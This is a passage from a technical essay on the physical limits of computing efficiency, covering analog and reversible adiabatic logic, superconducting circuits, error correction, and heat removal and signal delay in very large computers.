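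A larger change would be to compute inside the memory with analog signals. Each memory cell stores a number as an electrical conductance. Applying a voltage to the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet in one wire add up. A few movements of charge thus replace the thousands of switches in a digital multiply-add. Mamaluy and colleagues aim for 10^-15 to 10^-13 joules per operation with such devices. They regard that as 100 to 10,000 times better than present systems, but Rubin's energy per operation at its peak FP4 rate is already within their target range. The best case would be about 50 times more efficient than Rubin but still less efficient than the estimated limit for digital CMOS.

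Working chips give similar results. IBM's HERMES stores numbers in a material that changes between crystalline and glassy states. According to Katti and colleagues, it performs 9.8 × 10^12 operations per joule at low precision and 2.5 × 10^12 at higher precision, compared with 5.7 × 10^12 for the H100. HERMES uses an older manufacturing process, so the design may have more room to improve. But its cells vary and drift, and converting between analog and digital signals takes energy.

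In the long run, analog circuits might become more efficient than the digital limit allows, because neural networks tolerate errors. Mamaluy and colleagues point out that such error-tolerant computation can use less than 100 k_B T per switching event. So far this is only a theoretical possibility.

### Koomey's law and the time remaining

*Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard et al., 2011) found that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009. This trend, known as Koomey's law, began with vacuum tubes and continued through individual transistors and microprocessors. Engineers shrank components mainly to make computers faster and cheaper, but the smaller components also needed less charge.

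For decades, chipmakers reduced the voltage along with the size of the transistor. Halving both also halves the capacitance, so the energy per switch, which is proportional to CV², falls to an eighth. This stopped working in the early 2000s, because lower voltages required transistors that turn on more easily, and these leak more when off. Since then, the energy per switch has fallen mostly because capacitance has decreased.

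Jonathan Koomey and Samuel Naffziger wrote in Electronic Design in 2016 that the doubling time for efficiency had risen to about 2.6 years after 2000, which slowed growth from about a hundredfold per decade to about 15-fold. They also found that laptops improved faster in everyday use, doubling in efficiency every 1.7 years, because engineers reduced the power used by idle parts. These gains run out as idle power approaches zero, and they do little for AI chips that work around the clock.

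Estimates of how fast efficiency is now rising vary with the chips and number formats included. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) find in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that FP16 operations per watt in NVIDIA's best GPUs grew 55 percent a year, the same rate as in the original Koomey's law. Part of this growth came from circuits for matrix multiplication that NVIDIA added in 2017, a step it cannot repeat. Memory speed per watt grew only 19 percent a year. An Epoch AI overview gives 40 percent a year for leading AI chips, a doubling in about two years, but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, equivalent to 29 percent a year.

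Dense FP8 operations per joule rose about 3.4-fold in the four years from the H100 of 2022 to Rubin, or 36 percent a year. FP16 operations per joule rose only 55 percent in that time, probably because NVIDIA devoted more of the chip to lower precision. A rate of 40 percent a year therefore looks reasonable for the formats that AI now uses, but too high for the others.

The table shows how many years each rate would take to reach the CMOS limit from Rubin's FP4 efficiency.

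| Rate of improvement | 50-fold gain left | 240-fold gain left | 1,200-fold gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 1.57 years | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| 40 percent a year | 12 | 16 | 21 |
| Doubling every 2.6 years | 15 | 21 | 27 |

If efficiency rose 40 percent a year, it would reach the central estimate in about 2042. Progress will probably slow before then, as it already has in scientific computing. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the efficiency of the most efficient supercomputer rose from 4.5 to 65.4 gigaflop/s per watt between 2013 and 2023. The record in November 2026 is 73.3 gigaflop/s per watt, only 12 percent higher than in 2023.

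The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues use also suggests slower progress. It projects that the spacing between gates will shrink from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037 and that the supply voltage will fall to 0.6 volts. By the wire formula, these changes would make each switch's wiring only 1.7 times as efficient. Growth of 40 percent a year would require a 40-fold gain by then, most of which would have to come from using fewer switches per operation and moving less data.

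## Computing without erasing information

The Landauer limit applies only to erased bits, so a computer that erased nothing could in principle perform any number of operations per joule. Its logic would have to keep enough information to reconstruct every input from the output, and its circuits would have to recover the energy that represents each bit. Reversible logic alone saves very little, because charging and discharging a transistor's control terminal in a present chip takes more than 10,000 times the Landauer limit, whether or not the logic gate erases anything.

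### Reversible gates

A gate is reversible if each possible output comes from exactly one input. AND is not reversible, so designers embed it in a Toffoli gate, which passes two inputs, a and b, through unchanged and flips the third, c, if a and b are both 1.

| Input (a, b, c) | Output (a, b, c) |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
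| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 |

Every three-bit string appears exactly once among the outputs, so the gate loses no information, and applying it a second time restores the original input. The third output is a AND b if c starts as 0, and the opposite, NAND, if c starts as 1. NAND is enough to build any digital circuit.

Each AND built this way uses up a blank bit. A circuit that takes 10,000 gate operations for one FP64 operation would fill about 10,000 blank bits with intermediate results, which engineers call garbage. Erasing the garbage would release the heat the reversible gates had avoided, and keeping it would soon fill the memory. Landauer therefore considered reversible computing a dead end, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025).

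### Compute, copy, run backwards

In 1973, Charles Bennett found a way to clear the garbage without erasing it. Yves Lecerf had shown in 1963 that computation could be reversible, but Reilly and Lloyd found only one citation of his paper from the next three decades.

In Bennett's method, the computer first runs the program forwards with reversible gates and keeps all the garbage. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which erases nothing because the original stays in place. Finally, it undoes the gates in reverse order until every garbage bit is blank again and only the input and the copied answer remain.

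Suppose a computer must check whether four bits, a, b, c and d, are all 1. One Toffoli gate writes a AND b into a blank bit p, a second writes c AND d into q, and a third writes p AND q into r. The computer copies r into an output bit, then applies the third, second and first gates again, which returns r, q and p to 0. Reversing the gates adds three steps to the original four.

For a long program, the method roughly doubles the running time. Memory is a bigger problem, because the record of garbage grows by about one bit per step. A program of 10^12 steps that normally needs a million bits of memory would need a million times as much.

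In 1989, Bennett published a remedy that clears garbage along the way. In a simple version, the computer divides the program into a million segments of a million steps each. After each segment, it saves a snapshot of its working memory and runs the segment backwards to clear the garbage. It can later remove a snapshot by repeating the segment that produced it, starting from the previous snapshot. If the computer groups the segments into a thousand blocks and clears the snapshots inside each block before starting the next, it never holds more than about 2,000 snapshots, or 2 × 10^9 bits. That is 1/500 of the full record, and the program takes about eight times as many steps as the original.

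Repeatedly splitting the program in half saves even more memory. Only about 20 snapshots then exist at once, but the number of steps rises nearly 7,000-fold. In this scheme, the extra memory grows by one snapshot each time the program doubles in length, although Reilly and Lloyd describe it as a constant factor.

A chip could clear the intermediate results of each multiplication by reversing its steps as soon as the result was ready, without having to run whole programs backwards. It would then erase only the numbers it no longer needed. For LineShine's FP64 operations, this would reduce the erased bits from about 10,000 to 64 per operation, but would require roughly twice as many gate operations.

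### Charging a capacitor slowly

An ordinary chip loses CV²/2 whenever it charges a capacitor, because it applies the full supply voltage V at once. Adiabatic switching instead raises the supply voltage gradually, so that the voltage on the capacitor follows just behind it. If charging takes a time T, the current is I = CV/T, and a transistor with resistance R releases the heat

E = I²RT = (RC/T) × CV².

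The formula holds when T is much longer than RC, the time the capacitor needs to respond. Doubling T halves the current, which cuts the rate of heating to a quarter, but the heating lasts twice as long, so the loss per operation halves. The loss per operation is therefore proportional to speed. *Ballistic reversible gates matched to bit storage* (2018) describes the same relationship in simulations of superconducting circuits.

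Charging the present-day transistor from the previous section over a nanosecond would lose 2 × 10^-20 joules, seven times the Landauer limit, assuming a resistance of 10,000 ohms. Charging it abruptly loses nearly 800 times as much energy.

To recover the energy, the supply lowers its voltage just as gradually, and the charge flows back. The supply is usually a resonator, in which energy moves back and forth between a coil and the chip's capacitance. Its oscillating voltage both powers the gates and sets their timing, so engineers call it a power-clock.

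The logic has to be reversible because the circuit can discharge a capacitor without a sudden loss of energy only by connecting it to a supply at the same voltage. To match the voltage, the circuit must still have a record elsewhere of whether the capacitor holds a 1 or a 0. If that information is gone, the circuit may connect a charged capacitor to an uncharged line and lose CV²/2 at once, which is about 5,500 times the Landauer limit for the transistor above. *RENESIS* (2026) points out that the energy lost by erasing a bit in an adiabatic gate is therefore not k_B T ln 2.

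### Many slow processors

If an adiabatic chip runs at half speed, it performs half as many operations per second and loses half as much energy on each, so its power falls to a quarter. Two chips at half speed therefore do the work of one at full speed with half the power. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, gave this example to FirstPrinciples. Slowing the clock of an ordinary chip saves no energy per operation unless the voltage also falls, because the CV² loss does not depend on speed.

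N chips running at speed f perform Nf operations per second and use power in proportion to Nf². At fixed power, f must fall as 1/√N, so total speed rises as √N. A hundred times as many chips, each at a tenth of the speed, would do ten times as much computation for the same power. The hardware would cost a hundred times as much, and each kilogram of chips would do a tenth as much computation. The method suits only tasks that split into parallel parts, as most AI computation does.

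Adiabatic switching therefore increases operations per joule but reduces operations per kilogram. Designers might recover part of that loss by packing the cooler chips more closely, because silicon makes up only a thousandth of the mass of the 2026 AI rack and much of the rest supplies power or removes heat. In a large machine, the gain would depend on how heat leaves the interior.

### Silicon chips that recycle energy

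Vaire tested a chip called Ice River in August 2025. Earley told Clarke, in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, that the chip was a complete adiabatic system made in a 22-nanometre CMOS process. He said it combined a resonator with deliberately simple logic (shift registers and adders). Vaire's engineers had put most of their effort into the resonator.

Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* measures success by the recovery factor, which is the energy that drives the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1, and a chip with a factor of R_f recovers a share 1 − 1/R_f of the energy. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises an EE Times report, cites Earley for factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 megahertz. These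 factors mean recovering 44 and 29 percent of the energy, respectively. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2.

Vaire itself provides only partial support. Its white paper defines the factor but gives no results, and its abstract in AI Infra Summit's *Introduction to Near-Zero Energy Computing* (2025) states only that the first chip validated energy recovery at the logic level. Quantum Zeitgeist also dates the announcement to March 2025, before the test. However, Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, based on interviews with Vaire's engineers, reports a saving of about 30 percent, which matches the adder's factor of 1.41.

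The baseline for the 30 percent saving is less clear. Science News compares Ice River with a regular chip doing the same computation, but Quantum Zeitgeist compares it with the same kind of circuit driven by an ordinary square wave. A reversible adder usually needs more transistors than a conventional one, so its advantage over the best conventional adder could be smaller or nonexistent. Earley's plans for the second chip also suggest this. She told Clarke that it would concentrate on logic and aim for competitive performance, power and area as well as energy recovery. The list of articles on Vaire's website, which runs to September 2026, contains no results from a second chip, and Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, describes the company's silicon as a proof of concept.

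In simulations of a 16-nanometre process by Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), reported in *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic*, adiabatic gates used up to 3.8 times less energy than ordinary CMOS gates, and an adder used up to 5.3 times less. This type of logic still loses some energy abruptly. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) traces part of the loss to the threshold voltage below which a transistor does not conduct, and part to an output that unnecessarily charges a second time. In the same simulations, an imperfect power-clock at 3 gigahertz changed the simplest gate's energy use by less than 2 percent.

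Logic without such abrupt losses could in theory save much more energy. Sandia National Laboratories' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* describes simulations of a fully adiabatic circuit in an old 350-nanometre process. In the simulations, the energy used per device per cycle fell from more than 10^-14 joules to as little as 2 × 10^-18, and the circuit saved over 99 percent even after accounting for its greater complexity. Sandia also designed a resonator to recover more than 99.9 percent of the signal energy. Its engineers had made a test chip with a 720-stage shift register but were still testing it, so these gains have been shown only in simulation.

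The resonator may be the hardest part to build. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that have made adiabatic CMOS chips, none of which led to a commercially viable chip. He blames the resonator's coils, because a copper coil has resistance and so loses energy in every cycle, and one small enough to fit on a chip loses a lot. For a 100-watt chip of one square centimetre at 1 gigahertz, he calculates that copper coils would limit the gain to about 6-fold or 13-fold, depending on their shape, even if nothing else lost energy.

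As a remedy, he proposes a superconducting coil that stores energy mainly in the motion of its charge carriers instead of in a magnetic field, and so takes up less space. In his simulation, a supply with such coils recycled 29/30 of the energy. The coils must be cold, so they are most attractive for the chips that control quantum computers, because those chips already work at about 4 kelvins. He estimates that an AI accelerator such as NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds of layers of coils.

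### Superconducting logic

Superconducting circuits have no resistance to a steady current, and they can store a bit as the direction of a current in a loop. Their switches are Josephson junctions, which are thin barriers between two superconductors. A small current can cross the barrier without a voltage.

The best measurement so far is of the energy used to move bits. Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025), in *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, built a ring of 256 junctions, 50 micrometres apart, and cooled it to 4.2 kelvins. Vortices, small whirls of current that each carry one quantum of magnetic flux, represented the bits and circulated around the ring. The researchers calculated the power lost by multiplying the current by the voltage. Moving a bit past one junction dissipated less than k_B T ln 2 at speeds of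 up to 1.4 billion laps per second. This is consistent with Landauer's principle because the ring erases no information.

At 4.2 kelvins, the Landauer limit is 4 × 10^-23 joules. A real refrigerator at this temperature might use about 1,000 joules of electricity for each joule of heat it removes, which would raise the total to 4 × 10^-20 joules. Charging and discharging 50 micrometres of ordinary chip wire at 0.7 volts takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules, more than 100,000 times as much. This comparison favours the ring, because the ring performs no logic and its measured loss excludes the circuit that supplies its current. The ring is also far less compact than silicon circuits, with junctions about a thousand times as far apart as the transistor gates on a modern chip. In a second ring, Tolpygo and colleagues included devices intended for reversible logic, and the loss rose to about 16 times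 the Landauer limit. They attribute the increase to barriers between the two kinds of circuit and to uneven motion of the vortices.

Engineers have also built a small processor, MANA, from adiabatic superconducting gates, although its logic is not reversible. According to eeNews Europe's *Prototype microprocessor uses superconductor devices*, the gates use 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per junction at 5 gigahertz, about 35 times the Landauer limit at 4.2 kelvins. MANA's developers estimate that its technology is about 80 times as energy-efficient as leading semiconductor devices, including refrigeration. With the refrigerator assumed above, each junction would need 1.4 × 10^-18 joules, only 20 to 35 times less than a present transistor. Both comparisons are projections from single devices. The whole four-bit processor ran at 100 kilohertz, and separate parts of it ran at up to 2.5 gigahertz.

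Herr (2025), in *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic*, models a way to bring such gates close to the limit. Each gate works on copies of its inputs, and a special gate then disposes of the copies, dissipating about k_B T ln 2 for each. With realistic manufacturing differences among a billion devices, the average dissipation rises to about seven times the limit. The energy barrier that protects each bit can still be hundreds of times k_B T, because the circuit recovers the energy it uses to raise the barrier. But Herr estimates that the design would perform about 1,000 times fewer operations per second per unit of chip area than conventional superconducting logic.

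Such circuits can run faster if the state of a gate keeps moving instead of settling first. Tang, Ray and Crutchfield (2026), in *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation*, simulated this approach in two coupled superconducting devices that each hold one bit. If the second bit is 0, the operation sets the first to 1, which erases its previous value. If the second bit is 1, the operation flips the first, which is reversible. The first bit then holds the NAND of the two inputs. For random inputs, the operation erases half a bit on average, so the theoretical minimum heat released per operation is 0.35 k_B T.

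During the flip, the system's momentum carries the information while its position passes through the middle. In the simulations, this made the operation faster and more reliable than one that keeps each bit in a stable position, without using more energy. However, the protocols studied typically used 10 to 100 times the theoretical minimum energy, and nobody has yet tested this gate in an experiment.

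### Errors, new data and leakage

Even a perfectly efficient reversible computer has to erase the record of its errors. To correct an error, the machine compares redundant copies of its data and writes the result into fresh blank bits, which then contain random information about what went wrong. Reilly and Lloyd calculate that a computation of t steps, each with a small error probability ε, fills about

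t × ε log₂(1/ε)

bits in this way. The error rate therefore limits the number of operations per joule. At room temperature and an error rate of one in a thousand, the maximum is about 3 × 10^22, only 90 times the number of erasures a joule allows. At one in 10^15, it is nearly 7 × 10^33. A reversible machine as fast as the 2026 AI rack would then have to release only about 4 × 10^-14 watts to erase its errors.

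Errors can do more damage in Bennett's method than this minimum suggests. If a bit flips after the computer copies the answer but before it finishes running backwards, the garbage may not return to blanks, and the computer must then erase whatever is left. Real machines would therefore have to correct errors often, using extra gates that also lose energy.

New data from outside takes up blank memory too, so a machine that runs for years must erase old inputs or send them elsewhere. Erasing a billion bits per second at the Landauer limit releases only 3 × 10^-12 watts of heat.

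Leakage is more serious for silicon, because a slow transistor has more time to leak. If a transistor leaks a current I while its capacitor charges, the total loss is

E = RC²V²/T + IVT.

The first term falls as charging slows down and the second rises. The loss is smallest when the two are equal, at

T = C√(RV/I), with E = 2CV√(RIV).

For the transistor above, which leaks 2 × 10^-13 amperes, the best charging time is 12 nanoseconds and the loss is 3.4 × 10^-21 joules, slightly above the Landauer limit. For older transistors, which leak 10^-8 amperes, the best time is 0.05 nanoseconds and the loss is over 200 times greater. Adiabatic switching could therefore greatly reduce losses in modern low-leakage transistors, although a real circuit would lose more than this calculation suggests, because many of its transistors leak while only a few switch. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible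 Computing* (2021) notes that superconducting circuits trap magnetic flux almost indefinitely, so very low losses may be much easier to reach in them than in silicon.

### Objections to reversible chips

DeBenedictis lists the usual objections to reversible computing: complicated control, leakage, abrupt losses, larger circuits, lower speed and immature design tools. Supporters have partial answers to several of them. The *RENESIS* tool converts an ordinary circuit design into a reversible one in any of eight styles and compares the energy recovered with the extra circuitry required. Vaire plans to keep the reversible logic inside the chip so that existing software can run unchanged, according to Quantum Zeitgeist. Supporters rely on parallel work and closer packing to make up for the lower speed, but packing in more chips also raises the cost, Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at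 Northeastern University, told Science News.

DeBenedictis sees a recurring cycle in the field's history, in which a project builds a working test chip, sceptics list reasons it won't scale, and the next funder accepts those reasons as risks and pays for another test chip. But he told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before.

So far, the objections about cost and engineering seem stronger than any objection from physics. If the efficiency of AI chips keeps rising by 40 percent a year, the adder's recovery factor of 1.41 equals about one year of progress. A reversible chip that takes several years to develop would need a much larger gain to compete, and buyers would have to value the electricity it saves more than the extra silicon it needs. Reversible chips could become more competitive if ordinary CMOS approaches its limit in the 2040s, since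 further efficiency gains would then have to come from a different kind of circuit.

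## Heat removal and signal delay in large, dense computers

Reversible chips could sit closer together than ordinary ones because they would release less heat, but any computer that grows large enough becomes hard to cool, because it produces heat throughout its volume and releases it only through its surface. A machine twice as large in every dimension produces eight times as much heat but has only four times as much surface to release it. Spreading the parts out makes them easier to cool, but signals then take longer to travel between them.

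### The largest sphere that can cool itself by radiation

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who studies the long-term future of technology, works out the simplest case in the essay *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* (a "Jupiter brain" is an imaginary computer the size of a planet). A sphere of radius R floats in empty space and produces P watts of heat per cubic metre. A perfectly black surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ = 5.67 × 10^-8 is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. The temperature is steady when the heat produced equals the heat radiated:

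(4/3)πR³ × P = 4πR² × σT⁴, so R = 3σT⁴/P.

Sandberg uses a round figure of 100 watts per cubic centimetre, or 10^8 watts per cubic metre, for the heat output of solid processors. He sets the surface temperature at 3,600 kelvins, above which he expects all molecular matter to melt. At that temperature the surface radiates 9.5 million watts per square metre, which limits the computer's radius to 29 centimetres.

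No known electronics works at that temperature, since silicon melts at about 1,690 kelvins. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) used 600 to 1,000 kelvins, partly because simulated molecular gears began to fail in that range. At those temperatures, the radius shrinks to between 0.2 and 1.7 millimetres. At 350 kelvins, a normal chip temperature, it is 0.026 millimetres.

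Real machines are much less dense than a solid block of processors. The 2026 AI rack releases 227 kilowatts from 1,656 litres, or 0.14 watts per cubic centimetre. A sphere of such hardware could have a radius of up to 1.9 centimetres at 350 kelvins. The human brain produces a tenth as much heat per litre, so a sphere of brain tissue at body temperature could have a radius of up to 11 centimetres.

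The formula also assumes that heat reaches the surface without difficulty. In a solid sphere that conducts heat with conductivity k, the centre is hotter than the surface by

ΔT = PR²/6k.

Silicon at room temperature has a thermal conductivity of about 150 watts per metre per kelvin. By this formula, the centre of Sandberg's 29-centimetre sphere would have to be some 9,000 kelvins hotter than its surface. To keep the difference below 50 kelvins, a silicon sphere with the same heat output per unit volume could be only 2 centimetres in radius, so a larger machine would need a flowing coolant.

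### Carrying heat away with a liquid

A litre of water absorbs about 4,200 joules for each degree it warms, more than 3,000 times as much as a litre of air. Water that warms by 10 degrees has to flow at 5.4 litres per second to remove the rack's 227 kilowatts. Air that warms by the same amount would have to flow at 19 cubic metres per second, a wind of about 50 kilometres per hour through the whole front of the cabinet. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) puts the practical limit for air cooling at roughly 35 kilowatts per rack, because above that the fans become extremely loud and use too much energy.

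AI racks quickly passed the limit of air cooling. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists 120 to 140 kilowatts per rack for NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300, which cannot run without liquid cooling. The Rubin generation has no fans. *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026) reports that liquid cools every Rubin chip and network component.

Inside the rack, the hardest step is moving heat from the chip to the cooling water. *DeepStack* (2026), a study of chips with memory stacked on top, gives the Rubin GPU's heat output as at least 134 watts per square centimetre. A layer of liquid metal carries this heat from the chip to a metal plate with fine water channels. Without a coolant, the chip's surface would have to reach 2,200 kelvins to radiate as much heat.

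Laboratory methods can remove much more heat. Engineers can cut the channels into the back of the chip, so that the liquid flows within a fraction of a millimetre of the transistors. *A review of simulation, measurement techniques, and development in chip thermal design* (2026) reports that such channels removed about 3,000 watts per square centimetre, half the heat flux at the surface of the Sun, and used only 0.9 watts per square centimetre for pumping. *DeepStack* cites a version with channels through the chip that can remove 14,100 watts per square centimetre, about a hundred times Rubin's figure. Problems with packaging, reliability, maintenance and cost have so far kept the most advanced liquid cooling out of wide mass production.

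These figures apply to a single thin layer of silicon. If ten layers each produced as much heat as Rubin, 1,340 watts would have to pass through every square centimetre of the same surface, unless liquid also flowed between the layers. Present cooling can handle the best stacked designs in *DeepStack* only because the whole stack produces less than 80 watts per square centimetre, which is less than a single Rubin chip produces.

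Heat flux alone is a poor measure of how many bits a cooling system lets a computer erase, because the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, falls with temperature. Sandberg considers superfluid helium, a liquid that flows without friction near absolute zero. A one-metre pipe of it carries about 1.2 watts per square centimetre at 1.8 to 1.9 kelvins, less than a hundredth of Rubin's 134 watts. At the Landauer limit, however, the helium could carry away the heat from nearly twice as many bit erasures as Rubin's flux could at 350 kelvins. The helium must still release that heat somewhere, and a refrigerator that pumps it up to room temperature cancels the advantage.

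### The space that coolant takes up

Coolant channels use volume that could otherwise hold processors. In Sandberg's model, one square metre of channel cross-section can carry X watts. All the heat produced inside radius R has to cross the spherical surface at that radius, so the channels there need an area of PV/X, where V is the volume of computing hardware inside. Only the rest of the surface is available for more hardware:

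dV/dR = 4πR² − PV/X.

In a small machine, the second term is negligible and hardware fills nearly the whole sphere. At R = X/P, hardware fills 79 percent of it. In a very large machine, the two terms on the right almost cancel, which gives V ≈ 4πR²X/P. The amount of hardware then grows only with the surface area, and its share of the volume falls as 3X/(PR).

Sandberg applies the model to quantum-dot logic, a proposed technology that stores bits in the positions of single electrons and would release 62,000 watts of heat per cubic metre. He assumes that the channels carry 10^5 watts per square metre. In a sphere one kilometre in radius, hardware would fill 0.5 percent of the volume according to his equation, although he gives about 0.1 percent in the text. Without channels, the same hardware would fit in a sphere a sixth as wide, so the channels lengthen signal delays about sixfold. If the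 circuits ran at 3 percent of full speed and released a thousandth of the heat, hardware could fill 86 percent of the original sphere.

His value for X is cautious because it allows a temperature difference of only one degree. Water that flows at 2 metres per second and warms by 10 degrees carries 8.4 × 10^7 watts per square metre, or half that if the return pipes are included. For hardware like the 2026 rack, X/P is then about 300 metres. A sphere of that radius would be 79 percent hardware and would draw 13 terawatts, nearly four times the world's average electricity production. On Earth, power supply and the disposal of warm water would therefore limit the size of such a machine long before the space for pipes did.

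### Why speed grows more slowly than volume

Coolants, channels and radiators change how much heat can cross each square metre, but some maximum flux φ remains for any given technology. This determines how the speed of a machine grows with its size. If every operation releases a fixed heat e, a machine with surface area A performs at most

φA/e operations per second.

Once a computer's outer layer produces as much heat as the surface can pass, making the computer deeper doesn't let it compute faster. The interior must stay idle or hold memory that releases almost no heat. If hardware like the 2026 rack radiated its heat into space at 350 kelvins, this outer layer would be 6 millimetres thick.

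Folding the surface into fins raises the limit less than one might expect, because heat that leaves one fin may strike the next. All the heat must eventually cross the smallest convex surface that encloses the machine, which is the shape a tightly stretched sheet would take around it. A in the formula is the area of this convex surface, so large radiators outside the computer help by enlarging A.

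A reversible machine can use its interior, because at fixed power the total speed of N adiabatic devices rises as √N. The power here can be at most φA, since all of it leaves through the surface as heat. If a device that performs f operations per second loses bf joules on each, where b is a constant, the machine as a whole performs at most

√(φAN/b) operations per second.

Since N grows with the volume V, the total rate grows as √(AV). For a sphere of radius R, the rate of a reversible machine therefore grows as R^2.5, compared with R² for an irreversible one. Making the sphere a hundred times wider raises the rate 100,000-fold for the reversible machine and 10,000-fold for the irreversible one. The volume grows a millionfold, so computing density falls to a tenth of its former value in the reversible machine and a hundredth in the irreversible one.

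Michael Frank, a computer scientist who has worked on reversible computing since the 1990s, found this scaling for adiabatic circuits. In *Engines of Parsimony* (2020), Earley, who later co-founded Vaire, argues that no design can beat it if the machine is above absolute zero and power and heat can cross its surface only at a limited rate. Earley derived the result separately for quantum machines, classical machines with moving parts, and chemical machines.

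In the quantum case, noise from heat disturbs the computation, so the machine must keep checking for errors. Over very short times, the chance of an error grows with the square of the time since the last check, so checking twice as often halves the number of errors per second. The Margolus–Levitin bound limits the rate of checking according to the available energy, which grows with the machine's volume V. The rate at which the machine can remove the errors' entropy depends on its surface area A. Together, these again give a limit that scales as √(AV). If noise acts too fast for the machine to check within this early period, frequent checking no longer helps, and the limit scales only as A.

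In the chemical design, each processor is a large molecule in a solution, and random collisions push its computation one step forwards or backwards. A supply of fuel molecules makes forward steps slightly more likely. The difference between the two probabilities is called the bias, b. Net progress is proportional to b, and the heat released is proportional to b². A larger machine has less surface area (A) relative to its volume (V) through which to remove each processor's heat, so b must fall as √(A/V). The machine's total rate of computation therefore scales as √(AV).

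Earley gives the example of a ball one metre in radius, filled with processors 10 nanometres wide that each attempt one step per second. If the ball can radiate 500 watts per square metre, the bias can be as high as 0.4, and the ball completes about 1.8 × 10^24 net steps per second using 6 kilowatts. An irreversible machine at the Landauer limit could erase 2.2 × 10^24 bits per second with the same power, so at this size reversibility brings no advantage over perfect irreversible hardware. At a radius of one kilometre, the reversible machine would be about 26 times faster than the irreversible one. If each processor attempted a million steps per second, the reversible machine would be about 800 times faster even at a radius of one metre.

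Slowing down helps even more if the machine can grow as large as its heat allows. Sandberg's quantum-dot computer could have a radius of 470 metres at 3,600 kelvins without pumped coolant. At 3 percent of full speed, the radius could be 470 kilometres. Each cubic metre would perform about a thirtieth as many operations per second, but the volume would be a billion times larger, so the total would rise about 30-million-fold. This would probably be a poor choice if matter were expensive, but it might suit a builder with plenty of matter and limited ways to shed heat.

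### Errors and meetings inside a reversible machine

Two effects can take away the advantage of depth. The first is errors that arise in the interior. Outside disturbances enter through the surface, so their number grows with the surface area A, and the machine can remove the heat from correcting the errors they cause at any size. But radioactive decay and thermal noise cause errors throughout the volume V. Correcting these errors releases heat in proportion to V, so above some size, error correction alone produces as much heat as the machine can remove.

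Sandberg's 1999 paper gives a way to estimate this size. If a cubic metre holds ρ bits and each suffers ε errors per second, repairs at the Landauer limit release ρεk_B T ln 2 watts per cubic metre. Putting this into the formula for a radiating sphere gives

R = 3σT³/(ρεk_B ln 2).

His example has 10^18 bits per cubic metre and one error per bit every million seconds from causes other than thermal noise. At 300 kelvins, the maximum radius would be about 5 × 10^11 metres, three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At the much higher density of 10^27 bits per cubic metre, or about one bit per hundred atoms, the maximum is 480 metres. A larger machine at that density would need a lower error rate or better cooling than its surface provides.

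A hotter machine radiates more heat, so its permitted radius at first grows as T³, but thermal errors become exponentially more common as the temperature rises. Sandberg's formula puts the best temperature in his example at a little under 500 kelvins. This is probably too high, because the formula effectively treats each bit as having one chance per second to flip from thermal noise, while atoms in a solid vibrate about 10^12 times per second. Higher energy barriers could compensate for the extra chances to flip.

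The second effect concerns communication. Earley's second *Engines of Parsimony* paper (2020) compares two chemical processors that need to exchange data to wagons on crossing railway tracks. Each wagon holds the other's barrier open, so neither can pass until both are at the crossing. A wagon that arrives early cannot stop and wait, because waiting would erase the record of how long it had been there. Instead, it rolls back and forth near the crossing until the two happen to meet.

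With a small bias b, each processor is ready to exchange data only for a fraction of the time proportional to b, so two processors are ready together at a rate proportional to b². If b is one in a thousand, a processor needs about a thousand attempts for a net step of its own work but about a million for an exchange. The machine's total rate of exchanges grows as its volume V times b², which is proportional to its surface area A. A program that needs an exchange at every step would therefore lose the whole gain in scaling.

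Earley shows that no arrangement of the meeting avoids this penalty, but suggests two ways around it. The machine could let only a limited number of processors communicate at any time and give them a larger share of the fuel. A quantum machine of the kind described above could also run its operations in sequence and simulate many processors, as an ordinary computer does when it switches between tasks. The problem is mild in the one-metre ball because the bias b is 0.4. If the same design were enlarged to one kilometre, the bias would be about 0.013, and exchanges would proceed at less than 1/5,000 of the attempt rate.

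### How far a signal travels in one cycle

Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. It takes 2R/c to cross the diameter of a sphere of radius R, so if every part must be able to affect every other within a cycle of length t, the radius can be at most ct/2. If a part must also receive a reply within the cycle, the limit is ct/4.

| Length of one cycle | Largest radius, one-way signal | Largest radius, signal and reply |
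|---|---|---|
| 10^-15 seconds | 0.15 micrometres | 0.07 micrometres |
| 10^-12 seconds | 0.15 millimetres | 0.07 millimetres |
| 10^-9 seconds | 15 centimetres | 7.5 centimetres |
| 0.04 seconds | 6,000 kilometres | 3,000 kilometres |

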